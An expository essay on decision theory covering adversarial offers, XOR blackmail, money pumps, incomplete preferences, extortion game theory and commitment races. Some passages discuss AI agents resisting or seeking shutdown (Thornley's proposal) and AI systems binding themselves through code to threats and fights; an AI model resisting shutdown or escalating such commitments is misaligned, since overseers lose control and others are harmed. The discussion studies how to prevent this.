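
A sophisticated causal agent foresees on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday. It forecasts the result as an outside observer would and expects to lose $0.25, so it pays $0.20 to avoid the purchase. Yet it would have lost nothing by declining both offers. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of deals that guarantees a loss.

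The result depends on how the agent handles plans, and on when it adopts one:

| Causal agent | On Monday | On Tuesday | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Declines | Buys a box | Loses $0.25 on average |
| Sophisticated | Pays the fee | Gets no offer | Loses $0.20 for certain |
| Resolute, with a plan made on Monday | Declines | Buys a box | Loses $0.25 on average |
| Resolute, with a plan made before Sunday | Declines | Buys nothing | Loses nothing |

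Resolve alone is therefore not enough. The prediction is already fixed on Monday, so the plan that looks best to a causal agent is to decline the fee and buy a box. A resolute causal agent will carry out that plan, avoiding the certain loss but still losing money on average. Only a plan made before the seller's forecast takes into account how she will respond to it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a causal theory in which an agent follows whatever policy it would have committed to at its first decision. They find it hard to say which decision counts as the first. Suppose someone chooses on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans them on Friday, and they face Newcomb's problem on Saturday. Under this theory, they should take one box, but only because they had a trivial choice to make before the scan. An updateless agent doesn't have this problem, because it uses its prior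 whether or not it had anything to decide on Thursday.

### How causal theorists can respond

One defence is to be unpredictable. A buyer that picks a box by tossing a coin the seller can't forecast will find $3 in it at least half the time, and so gains at least 50 cents on average. However, under causal decision theory the buyer never has a reason to prefer the coin. Tossing is no better than picking a box directly when both look equally good, and it looks worse when one box looks better than the other. The seller can also empty both boxes whenever she sees a coin. A causal agent then has a good reason not to toss, so it buys a box directly and loses money as before.

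Some causal theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent knows it will make it. If the agent can't flip a coin to decide, none of the three options is ratifiable. An agent that knows it will buy one box would rather have the other, and an agent that knows it will buy neither expects both to be full, so it would rather buy one.

Causal theorists might also doubt that anyone could set up such a sale. Neal makes a similar argument about Newcomb insurance, a related puzzle with a sequence of decisions. Neal thinks that only a predictor able to simulate people's thoughts could set up the puzzle, and that causal reasoning would then lead to a sensible decision, though perhaps only after some wavering. This defence is weaker for software, because a seller who has a program's code can run it.

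A more direct response is to defend the agent's change of mind between Monday and Tuesday. Causal agents also change their minds in Newcomb's problem, but there the predictor examines them in between, which ends their influence over the prediction. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday in the seller's scheme. The agent judges the purchase differently only because it is a future choice on Monday and a present one on Tuesday. Schwarz, who holds that an agent controls only its present choice, could accept this. But the agent then pays 20 cents to stop itself from making a choice that it will consider rational the next day, even though it learns nothing in the meantime.

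Causal theorists can avoid the loss without giving up two-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest an agent that holds several probability assignments at once and judges each option by the assignment least favourable to it. This agent buys neither box in the adversarial offer, because box 1 is probably empty on one assignment and box 2 is probably empty on another. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that yields $1,000 more on every assignment. The adversarial offer is therefore an argument against standard causal decision theory, but not against everyone who two-boxes.

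### XOR blackmail

Evidential agents are vulnerable to a different scheme. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) introduces it with an AI that trades stocks. The AI sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher known for honesty has read its source code and sends it a message. Yudkowsky and Soares use a simpler version. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether it is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these statements is true:

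- There are no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule. The name "XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two". Each policy leads to these outcomes:

| Policy | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | Gets a letter and loses $1,000 | Gets no letter and loses $1,000,000 |
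| Refuse if a letter comes | Gets no letter and loses nothing | Gets a letter and loses $1,000,000 |

Refusing is never worse, and it is $1,000 better when there are no termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, the policy of paying costs $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for the policy of refusing.

An evidential agent that has received the letter still pays. Given the letter, paying would mean that the house is sound and refusing would mean that it is infested, so the agent compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000. Paying has no effect on whether there are termites. It only makes the agent one that gets such letters when the house is fine, which is 99% of the time in this example and 99.6% of the time for the AI that trades stocks.

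Causal and functional agents both refuse to pay. The causal agent treats the letter and the termites as fixed, so paying would only lose it $1,000. The functional agent refuses because a different answer would have changed whether the letter came, but not whether the house has termites.

Evidential theorists' answer to the smoking lesion doesn't work in the termite case. They argue that an agent that notices its own urge to smoke has already learned whatever smoking would tell it about the lesion, so it can smoke. In the termite case, an agent that knows itself perfectly and is almost certain it will pay would still see refusing as terrible news. It avoids this problem only if it is completely certain that it will refuse, because it then cannot work out what paying would be evidence of.

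Before any letter arrives, the evidential agent prefers a policy of refusing to pay. At a 1% chance of termites, a sophisticated evidential agent would pay up to $990 for a contract that forced it to refuse, while a resolute one could simply plan to refuse and do so. Unlike in the seller's scheme, the agent learns something between its two judgements, when the letter arrives. The case also differs from ordinary blackmail, because the sender neither causes nor threatens any harm and has no power over the termites.

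Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue for functional decision theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, using counterexamples to both evidential and causal decision theory. The termite letter and the adversarial offer partly support their argument, because an agent that compares policies by their value before the forecast loses nothing to either scheme.

### Money pumps and foresight

A trader can also exploit an agent without predicting anything, if its preferences are badly structured. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a professor in 1955 who is choosing between three contracts:

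- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

He prefers A to B and B to C, since each time he gains rank for only slightly less pay. But he also prefers C to A, since C pays much more. He starts with A. The dean charges him $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. These trades are a money pump, because they leave him $60 poorer with the contract he started with, and he is willing to repeat them.

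The professor would avoid this loss if he knew the dean's whole plan and reasoned backwards. Suppose that the dean charges a small payment for the last swap only, and let A− be contract A minus that payment. The professor would swap B for A−, so taking B at the second step would leave him with A−, and he prefers C to that. He therefore accepts the first swap, refuses the second, and ends up with C without paying anything.

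Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), showed that a persistent trader can get round this defence. His pump assumes that the agent would go on trusting its own later rationality even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found one that does not need this assumption. In a version that Gustafsson's book analyses, the dean makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

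1. Swap A for A−.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

At the third offer, the professor would take C. At the second, he is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first offer he is choosing between A− and B, and he takes A−. He has paid to keep a contract he could have kept for free by refusing every offer. Like the causal agent on Monday, he pays because he foresees a later choice he wants to prevent. If a small bonus on every option never changes his preferences, the dean can add more offers and make him pay over a million dollars.

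A defender of sophisticated choice can say that the professor's first choice is sensible, since he cannot now make himself refuse the later offers. Gustafsson agrees, and blames the professor's cyclic preferences. A resolute professor with the same preferences could plan to refuse everything and keep A. *Money Pump with Foresight* accepts that a resolute chooser cannot be exploited, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, on the grounds that rational action is a local matter. Rabinowicz also questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational.

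Well-ordered preferences protect an agent from the dean, but not from someone who forecasts its choices. The causal agent in the seller's scheme loses money even though it has no cycle in its preferences, prefers more money to less, and assigns precise probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that an evidential agent would also pay on Monday if it knew that it would reason causally on Tuesday, so the fault lies in the rule for choosing on Tuesday.

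### Incomplete preferences

Some agents are open to a milder kind of pump because they cannot compare all their options. Someone may prefer neither an apple to an orange nor an orange to an apple, and still feel the same way if the apple costs a penny. This differs from indifference, which a penny would break. Let A be the apple, A− the apple minus a penny, and B the orange. A trader gives this person two choices in turn:

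1. Keep A, or give it up and go on.
2. Take A− or B.

Going on seems acceptable, because it might lead to B. Taking A− also seems acceptable, because it is no worse than B. But someone who does both has paid a penny for an apple they already had. The trader can't count on this, since the person might equally well take B.

Gustafsson argues that the mistake is to go on at the first step. Another solution lets the agent's history limit its later choices. Under a rule called dynamic strong maximality, an agent may follow a plan only if no better plan is open to it now or was open to it earlier. At the second step, this rule excludes A− because the agent could have kept A, so the agent takes B.

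The rule gives up separability, since an agent that came across A− and B for the first time could take either. Gustafsson regards the apple as a sunk cost that should no longer count at the second step. But the rule is less demanding than resolute choice. The resolute hitchhiker hands over money it would rather keep, whereas this agent uses its history only to decide between options it does not rank. An agent that follows the rule provably never ends up with something worse than it could have had under another plan, provided that it knows the decision tree and the tree contains no chance events. The result extends to uncertain events whose probabilities do not depend on what the agent would do afterwards. It does not cover the hitchhiker's case, because the driver's decision depends on whether the hitchhiker would pay.

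In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes using incomplete preferences to stop AI agents from resisting shutdown. The proposed agent has preferences between possible "lives" of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. It might prefer making more paperclips to making fewer in a week, and likewise in a month, but it has no preference between any week and any month. Thornley argues that such an agent won't give anything up to change when people shut it down. An agent that ranked every life could be neutral about shutdown only if a short life and a long one were exactly equal in value. Any small improvement to either life would then give it a reason to resist shutdown or to seek it.

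Money pumps threaten this proposal, because an agent that expected to meet one might fill the gaps in its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can keep its gaps and use resolute choice. Some philosophers call resolute choice irrational because it lets the past affect present choices. Thornley thinks this objection hardly matters for an agent that people design, and that the important question is whether designers can train the agent to make a plan and keep to it.

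A history-sensitive rule can still lead an agent to swap between options that it does not rank. Suppose an agent has A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+, which is better than A. Keeping A would rule out A+, so the rule requires the agent to take B, and then allows it to keep B or swap it for A+. If B were a life of a different length from A, the agent would have acted to change the length of its life, even though it does not rank the two. Defenders of the rule answer that the agent may still end up with either B or A+, so it has not acquired a preference between them. A designer who wants the agent to leave its off switch alone would have to check whether it ever makes the first swap.

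### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Money pumps also appear in a well-known argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility, but every step of the argument has a gap. Its premises are that agents that violate the axioms of expected utility theory are open to exploitation, that developers will work hard to make their systems capable, and that capable systems don't let others exploit them.

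The first step has a gap because exploitation arguments do not cover all the axioms. Gustafsson finds money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but only something close to a money pump against agents that violate continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid any chance of a terrible outcome, even one in a trillion, which may be unwise but isn't a certain loss.

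The next step depends on the assumption that protection against money pumps is worth the resources it takes. An agent loses nothing through a weakness that nobody exploits, and to exploit one, a trader needs to know the agent's preferences and have the right goods to offer. Traders can also cheat an agent whose preferences are perfectly ordered, by lying to it or by knowing more about the market. Checking every choice for consistency takes computing power that the agent could use for something else. Company boards lack such protection, because majority voting can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three projects X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, majority votes will favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Yet boards go on voting, and their companies survive in competitive markets.

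Even if the conclusion were true, we could predict very little from it. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. It still maximises expected utility if it values a banana most at noon, a carrot most at one o'clock and an apple most at two. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so we can't predict what the agent will do without also specifying what it is likely to want.

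These objections still allow the weaker claim that competition should make AI agents harder to exploit in situations where others would often try. If so, developers have more reason to worry about the adversarial offer than about the dean's contracts, because the dean has to find an agent with an unusual cycle in its preferences, while the seller only needs a causal agent that likes money and whose choices she can predict slightly better than chance.

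### Is the poorer agent less rational?

Causal decision theorists, including Schwarz in *On Functional Decision Theory*, say that two-boxers end up with less money because the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor pays anyone she expects to take one box, however they reach that choice. They add that calling one-boxing irrational assumes the point in dispute.

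Causal theorists grant that causal agents predictably end up with less, and that before the prediction these agents would pay to become one-boxers. They reply that an agent can be rational and still do badly. This is easiest to accept in Newcomb's problem, where a causal agent usually faces an empty box and takes the most it can still get. It is harder to accept in the adversarial offer, where the seller gives no reward for declining and a causal agent could keep its dollar by doing so. Causal theorists have to say that the agent was right to act on an estimate that it would abandon as soon as it had acted.

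Evidential theorists cannot defend their view by pointing to wealth either. Imagine 1,000 homeowners who would pay if they received the termite letter and 1,000 who would refuse, with 10 infested houses in each group. The payers receive 990 letters and lose $1,000 on each. The refusers receive 10 letters, and each recipient loses $1,000,000 to termites. Among people who receive a letter, those who pay are far better off. But across all the houses, the payers lose $990,000 more, because both groups have the same number of infested houses and only the payers send money to the predictor. Payers are richer only if the comparison starts after the letter arrives.

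## Whether refusing threats pays

Unlike the sender of the termite letter, a blackmailer controls the harm and usually has to give something up to inflict it. If she expects a target to refuse, she may decide not to make the threat. A policy of refusing can therefore save the target money, but only if it prevents enough threats to make up for the harm from those that are still made.

### The blackmail game

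In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extortion is a game with three moves. The threatener decides whether to make a threat and how large to make it, the target gives in or refuses, and the threatener then does or does not carry out the threat. Suppose that she demands 10, that the harm would cost the target 100, and that inflicting it would cost her 5. The tree has four endings that matter:

| Ending | Target | Threatener |
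|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat; the target pays | −10 | +10 |
| Threat; the target refuses; the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Threat; the target refuses; the threatener does the harm | −100 | −5 |

Backward induction starts with the last move. After a refusal, the threatener can no longer get the 10, and doing the harm would leave her 5 worse off, so she backs down. The target sees that the threat is empty and refuses, so the threatener gains nothing by making it.

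The result changes if she can bind herself first. Suppose she signs a contract under which she forfeits 20 if she backs down. If the target refuses, she loses 5 by doing the harm and 20 by backing down, so she would do the harm. The target therefore pays 10 rather than lose 100, and the threatener gets her 10 without paying the forfeit or doing the harm. The economist Schelling (1956) explains in *An Essay on Bargaining* why such a person wants to be bound: "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". The weakness of a forfeit is that the target can offer whoever would collect it a small sum to cancel the contract.

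Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four ways to make a costly threat believable. The threatener can bind herself irrevocably, agree to forfeit something if she backs down, leave the target unsure what it would be rational for her to do, or seem irrational, which is easiest if she really is irrational. A reputation for punishing can also make a threat believable. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it will have later accidents to deal with. If being seen to punish brings a threatener more than 5 in later payments, she will carry out the threat even without a contract.

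Backward induction excludes one other Nash equilibrium of this game. Suppose the target will refuse whatever happens, and the threatener knows this. She makes no threat, because a binding one would leave her 5 worse off, and neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. This equilibrium is not subgame-perfect, because if a bound threatener did make her demand, refusing would leave the target 90 worse off than paying. Like an unbound threat, the target's refusal works only as long as nobody tests it.

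### Ellsberg's critical risk

A target often can't tell whether the threatener is bound. Let *e* be the probability that she will do the harm if the target refuses, *h* the size of the harm and *d* the demand. Paying costs *d*, and refusing costs *e* × *h* on average. The target should therefore pay if

*e* > *d* / *h*.

An agent that faces a demand of 10 and a threatened harm of 100 should pay if the chance that the threat will be carried out is above 10%. Strategists call this threshold the critical risk and credit the idea to Ellsberg. If the harm were 1,000, the critical risk would be only 1%, so larger threats work even when the target mostly disbelieves them. Schelling says that a threat is too large only if its size makes it less credible.

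The formula assumes that payment prevents the harm and brings no further demands. If the threatener will still do the harm with probability *r* after being paid, the target should pay only if *e* is above *d*/*h* + *r*. A threatener may therefore need to make a believable promise not to do the harm if she is paid, as well as a threat. If paying once would bring four more demands of the same size, which the target would also pay, giving in costs 50 in total and the critical risk rises to 50%.

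In a nuclear crisis, each side may also be unsure how much risk the other will accept. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* models such a crisis as a sequence of moves under incomplete information, which gives critical risk a better basis in game theory. The model also exposes inconsistencies in earlier, less fully specified analyses, several of which concluded that the more resolute state would win.

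### Paying and refusing as policies

Critical risk applies to a target that has already received a threat. Before any threat arrives, the target's policy may also affect how many it will receive. Let *a* be the chance that someone threatens an agent that pays, and *b* the chance that someone threatens an agent that refuses. The payer expects to lose *a* × *d*, and the refuser expects to lose *b* × *e* × *h*. Refusing is the better policy if

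*b* < *a* × *d* / (*e* × *h*).

Suppose that a payer has a 50% chance of receiving a threat and that threateners always carry out their threats. With the same demand and harm as before, the payer loses 5 on average and the refuser loses 100 × *b*. Refusing is better only if *b* is below 5%, which means that it must prevent more than nine threats in ten. The condition is easier to meet if threateners often back down, and harder if the harm is larger:

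| Chance of execution | Refusing pays if *b* is below (harm 100) | Refusing pays if *b* is below (harm 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |

If the policy does not influence threateners, *b* equals *a* and the condition reduces to Ellsberg's rule. This happens in the last row for a harm of 100, where the chance of execution equals the critical risk.

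An updateless agent refuses only if it expects *b* to be low enough, and otherwise pays. A resolute agent refuses if it adopted a plan to do so while the plan could still discourage threats. A sophisticated agent that faces a bound threatener pays, because by the time it chooses, it can no longer affect whether she threatens it. Anyone who can predict that it will pay has a reason to threaten it.

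The threatener does a similar sum. If she is bound to do the harm and the target will pay with probability *p*, her threat is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above one third. She therefore has no reason to threaten a target that reliably refuses, or even one that refuses 70% of the time, since threatening the latter would lose her 0.5 on average. If a threat arrives anyway, the target that refuses 70% of the time loses 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 73 on average, while the one that reliably refuses loses 100. Refusing 70% of the time instead of always raises the highest *b* at which the policy is worthwhile from 5% to about 6.8%. However, the target must actually leave the decision to chance, and threateners must know that it will.

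### When refusal does not deter

The case for refusing depends on what threateners can forecast. Suppose they correctly forecast a target's policy with probability *q*, and threaten only targets they expect to pay. For each threatener with an opportunity, a payer then receives a threat with probability *q* and a refuser with probability 1 − *q*. If threateners always carry out their threats, refusing is better only if

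*q* > *h* / (*h* + *d*).

In the example, that is 100/110, or about 91%. If the harm were 1,000, the forecasts would have to be more than 99% accurate. Higher stakes require better forecasts because the refusers who are harmed are those the threatener mistakes for payers. In the hitchhiker's problem, the disaster happens to agents whom the driver expects to refuse, so higher stakes favor paying even if she forecasts badly. An accuracy of about 50.03% is enough to make paying the better policy there.

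Even good forecasts may not protect a refuser if the threatener loses little by carrying out her threats. Suppose half of all targets are payers and forecasts are 95% accurate. Of the targets she expects to refuse, 5% will pay. Threatening one of them brings her 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average, and she has to carry out the threat 95% of the time. If she loses less than about 0.53 each time she does so, she will threaten everyone. A refuser then receives as many threats as a payer and loses ten times as much.

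Some threateners may also be indifferent to whether the target pays. They might enjoy doing the harm, or send everybody the same threat without checking. If all other threateners forecast perfectly, refusing is the better policy only if fewer than one in ten of the threateners a payer would meet are indifferent. An agent that could tell the two kinds apart could refuse the calculating threateners and pay the indifferent ones. But calculating threateners would then have a reason to pose as indifferent, which is close to the last technique on Ellsberg's list.

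Refusal also cannot deter a threatener who commits herself before she has any idea how the target will respond. Schelling says that a target has to show its disbelief or obstinacy before the threatener commits herself, and that it "does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" once the threat is on its way. An updateless agent need not have shown her anything in person if she predicted its policy before committing herself. If she made no prediction, its refusal could not have stopped her, and paying is the better policy by the agent's prior. The agent might still refuse if that would deter others who learn of it later.

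### The uses of irrationality

Besides resolving to refuse, a target can arrange things so that a threatener has nothing to gain. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argues that being rational, well informed and in full control of one's own property can be a disadvantage in a conflict. He says that a person could, in principle, escape extortion by drugging his brain, going somewhere conspicuously remote, having a court impound his assets, or breaking the hand he signs cheques with.

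The same qualities can help a threatener. In Schelling's example, a stranger comes to someone's door and threatens to stab himself there unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because a calm man would have to convince the householder that he would do something so plainly against his own interests.

Laws and institutions can give people these advantages without damaging their minds or hands. Schelling cites an old English law that made it a serious crime to pay off coastal pirates. In the blackmail game, a penalty worth more than 90 would make paying worse than suffering the harm, so even a sophisticated target would refuse. One reason for such a law is that a single refusal may do little to discourage pirates, while the refuser bears all the harm. The secret ballot prevents a voter from proving how he voted, so someone who threatens him can still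 punish him but cannot make the punishment depend on his vote. In terms of critical risk, the chance of harm is the same whether or not he complies, so he has no reason to comply.

The law can also make threats riskier for the threatener. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* suggests that making extortion a crime works reasonably well because most people dislike risk. It also mentions the less practical defence of building up assets that are useless to anyone else, such as a doctorate, which its owner cannot hand over.

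### Whether to carry out a failed threat

A threatener without a contract could rely on resolve, as a refuser does. If her threat failed, she would then have to carry it out, even though doing so could only make her worse off. Philosophers have mostly discussed this in connection with nuclear deterrence, where the threat is meant to prevent a wrong.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and would be wrong. Kavka assumes that when so much is at stake, and the risk of doing something inherently evil is small, one should do whatever has the highest expected utility. The nation is therefore right to form an intention that it would be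 wrong to act on. The intention helps by deterring the rival, and if it succeeds, the nation never retaliates.

But Kavka also argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention, since it knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. He used the same view of intentions five years later in the toxin puzzle. A good agent that wants to deter the attack may therefore have to corrupt itself, for example through re-education that leaves it caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. An already vengeful nation might even be wrong to reform. Kavka notes that a defender could instead hand the decision to people known to want revenge, or to a machine programmed to retaliate. Self-corruption is similar, since it leaves the decision to a future self that is willing to retaliate.

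Carrying out a failed threat is sometimes easier to justify. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Finkelstein (1999) argues that it may become permissible to inflict a previously forbidden harm once the threat has failed to prevent the wrong, and gives the example of a military commander. Kavka's case differs because he stipulates that the nation's reasons against retaliating remain conclusive.

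Gauthier originally argued that retaliating could be rational. In MacIntosh's account of the argument (*Retaliation Rationalized*, 1991), an agent that wants to minimise harm does best to intend to retaliate, so this intention is rational. Since nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, the retaliation must be rational too. Mark Vorobej answers that even if an act is rational when it follows from the best disposition, the best disposition changes after an attack, because a disposition to retaliate can no longer prevent the attack and can only add to the harm. Gauthier could reply that the best kind of agent does not reconsider, but after an attack it is also better to be an agent that does.

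MacIntosh finds Vorobej's objection compelling and proposes another way to keep retaliation rational. If different preferences would better serve an agent's present ones, the agent should adopt them. It would then want to retaliate, so retaliating would not go against its preferences. Schwarz similarly proposes changing the preferences of the agent being threatened, by giving it enough pride to refuse blackmail. The philosopher David Lewis rejects Gauthier's inference. In *Devil's Bargains*, he argues that the intention and the act must be judged separately, because the rationality of one does not settle the rationality of the other.

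By 1994 Gauthier had withdrawn his defence of deterrence. In *Assure and Threaten*, he considers two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. The one whose farm lies further along it plans to stop helping, because he knows that the other needs the lane enough to maintain her part alone. She threatens to let it fall into ruin if he stops. If he stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves her without a usable lane, which is worse for her than if she had never made the threat and had maintained it alone. By Gauthier's condition, she should therefore not carry it out. Since she can foresee this, she cannot sincerely make the threat. The hitchhiker's promise does meet the condition.

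Gauthier then softens this conclusion by considering policies rather than single threats. A firm may lose money each time it punishes a competitor for cutting prices and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. In that case, it is rational for the firm to punish. But a policy cannot justify an "apocalyptic" threat, one that would bring disaster on the threatener if it failed. The loss would outweigh everything the policy had gained or could be expected to gain, so a rational agent would not carry out the threat and cannot sincerely make it.

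Gauthier's test limits the target of a threat in the same way as it limits the threatener. Suppose an agent has a policy of refusing threats, and a bound threatener now demands 10 from it. The agent will lose 100 if it refuses. By Gauthier's test, it should refuse if the policy saves it more than ten payments of 10 over time, counting both the threats the policy has already prevented and those it will prevent. If refusing would lead to the agent's destruction, perhaps no number of avoided payments would be enough.

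Gauthier suggests that it may be rational to adopt a policy of resisting would-be threateners, and that threats might be altogether irrational among fully rational people. The argument from resolve alone does not show this. If refusing a bound threatener is rational because it was the best policy at the start, punishing a refuser can be rational for the same reason. In the blackmail game, a threatener who expects more than a third of her targets to pay has good reason, judged by her prior beliefs, to punish the rest. A population of updateless agents could include both successful blackmailers and successful refusers, depending on who predicts whom.

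### Threats, offers and the baseline

An agent with a policy of refusing threats must be able to recognise them. The driver in the desert will leave the hitchhiker there unless the hitchhiker will pay for the ride. An agent that mistook this offer for blackmail and refused would probably die.

*Extortion and trade negotiations* represents extortion as a tree that includes a default, the outcome if the extorter makes no threat. Giving in must be the best outcome for the extorter but worse than the default for the target. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the extorter than either backing down or the default. With the same facts, a demand can be judged differently depending on which default is used. If the driver's default is to drive on, she is making an offer, because a paid ride is better for the hitchhiker than no ride. But if she has a duty to rescue stranded people, the default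 is arguably a free ride, and her demand makes the hitchhiker worse off.

People disagree about where the baseline should come from. It could be what has usually happened, what the other party would do if it had no hope of influencing the target, or what the target has a right to. In Gauthier's story, the farmers have always shared the work. If that custom is the baseline, the farmer who threatens to abandon the lane is defending a fair arrangement. But if she could not influence her neighbour, she would maintain the lane alone, so by the second baseline she is using a threat to extract labour from him. A baseline of rights can also be unclear. Someone may lawfully tell a woman about her husband's affair, so keeping quiet could seem like a service that person is free to sell to the husband, yet the law treats the sale as blackmail.

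An updateless agent can sometimes decide whether to pay without a baseline for what the other party would do if it made no threat. Suppose the agent knows how the driver and the blackmailer would each respond to its policy. If its policy were to refuse both, the driver would leave it to die in the desert and the blackmailer would not threaten it, so it does better to pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer. This works only if their responses are already fixed. In bargaining, the other party may be choosing a policy too, and what it would do without a threat may depend on what it expects the agent to accept.

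Schelling describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet that he will not pay more than $16,000, so that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $15,000. The buyer's final offer of $16,000 leaves the seller $1,000 better off than no sale, but $1,500 worse off than an even split of the gains, at a price of $17,500. A seller who refuses the offer loses a profitable sale, but one known to accept such offers will receive more of them. Any commercial offer carries some pressure of this kind because, as Schelling points out, it comes with the threat of "no sale".

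Two people who agree to split the gains evenly still need a baseline from which to measure them. Suppose the buyer could also do $2,000 of damage to the house if the sale fell through, at no cost to himself. If they measure their gains from a failed sale followed by that damage, the seller's fallback is $13,000, and the even-split price falls from $17,500 to $16,500. The buyer gains $1,000 without doing any damage. To avoid rewarding him, the seller has to measure from the undamaged house and refuse to consider the damage.

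Negotiators sometimes keep threats out of a negotiation by restricting what they may discuss. In Schelling's example, two countries are negotiating over tariffs on cheese and cars, and one wants to threaten a punitive tariff on something else. If the other's representatives have no authority to discuss other goods, the first has to save the threat for another occasion. The restriction does not settle what cheese tariff would be fair, and if the countries measure from different baselines, each may still refuse the other's terms as extortion.

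## What binding costs when others commit and knowledge is missing

A threatener who commits before her target does gets what she demands, but she makes no threat if she knows the target has already committed to refusing. Each side therefore wants to commit first. If both commit before learning what the other has done, each is bound to a plan that made sense only if the other could still give way.

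### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) calls this a commitment race and illustrates it with the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

Let winning be worth 1, yielding −1 and crashing −10. Suppose an agent believes that if it waits, the other will commit and it will have to yield, so waiting is worth −1. If it commits now, it wins if the other yields, which has probability *p*, and otherwise crashes. Committing is therefore worth

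*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−10) = 11*p* − 10.

This is better than −1 if *p* is above 9/11, or about 82%. An agent that puts *p* at 90% values committing at −0.1, so it commits. If the other agent makes the same estimate, it commits too, and each loses 10. Both calculated correctly but were wrong about each other. A more hopeful agent might think that if it waited, the other would still swerve with probability *p*, in which case both would swerve and lose nothing. It would commit only if *p* were above 90%.

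Kokotajlo thinks the agents most prone to such races are those that accept separability, meaning they look only at the consequences of their acts and ignore how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves. An agent comes first in the race if it commits before it has learned what the other will do, and the other then learns of the commitment while still free to respond. It need not commit earlier in time. Updateless choice doesn't end the race, since an agent that becomes updateless in effect makes a large number of commitments at once and has a reason to do so as early as possible.

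Parfit had imagined something similar in *Reasons and Persons*. Two people share a desert island, and each can see how the other is disposed to act. One becomes disposed to carry out every threat, and enslaves the other by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. The slave escapes by becoming disposed to ignore every threat, since threatening such a person is pointless. Then the master forgets about the change and demands a coconut, the slave refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit thinks the slave was right to change, because the risk was small and the benefit great, but irrational to withhold the coconut. The master could have kept control by threatening in advance to set off the bomb if the slave ever changed.

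Races can also end badly when both sides only want to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems, A and B, that commit to punishing anyone who bullies them but define bullying differently. B objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. A uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of a resource, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. A could gain at most 100 and B at most 50, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33. Each sees the split that the other considers fair as bullying, so they fight.

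Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early pushes agents to do it while they still know little, so they may not yet be capable enough to see this coming and choose a better commitment when it matters. People rarely fight to the death over such things, but software can alter its code to make commitments that people can't. Kokotajlo tells of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to do it. Kokotajlo also once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that the resolution wasn't binding.

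Yudkowsky thinks only foolish agents get caught in such races. Suppose he and another player can share $10 if they agree on a split and otherwise get nothing, and he considers $5 each fair. He would accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, and a demand for $9 with a probability slightly below 5/9, so either demand would earn the other player slightly less than $5 on average. The other player therefore gains nothing by demanding more than $5, however early they commit to it.

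This policy also reduces what the players lose when they disagree about fairness. If the other player sincerely believes that $6 is fair and will not budge, the two still reach a deal about five times in six, so on average they lose about a sixth of the money, which is far better than a war. But the other player may be using the same kind of policy to move Yudkowsky's idea of fairness towards $6, and the argument doesn't show whose idea should prevail. Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for this one game into a general decision theory.

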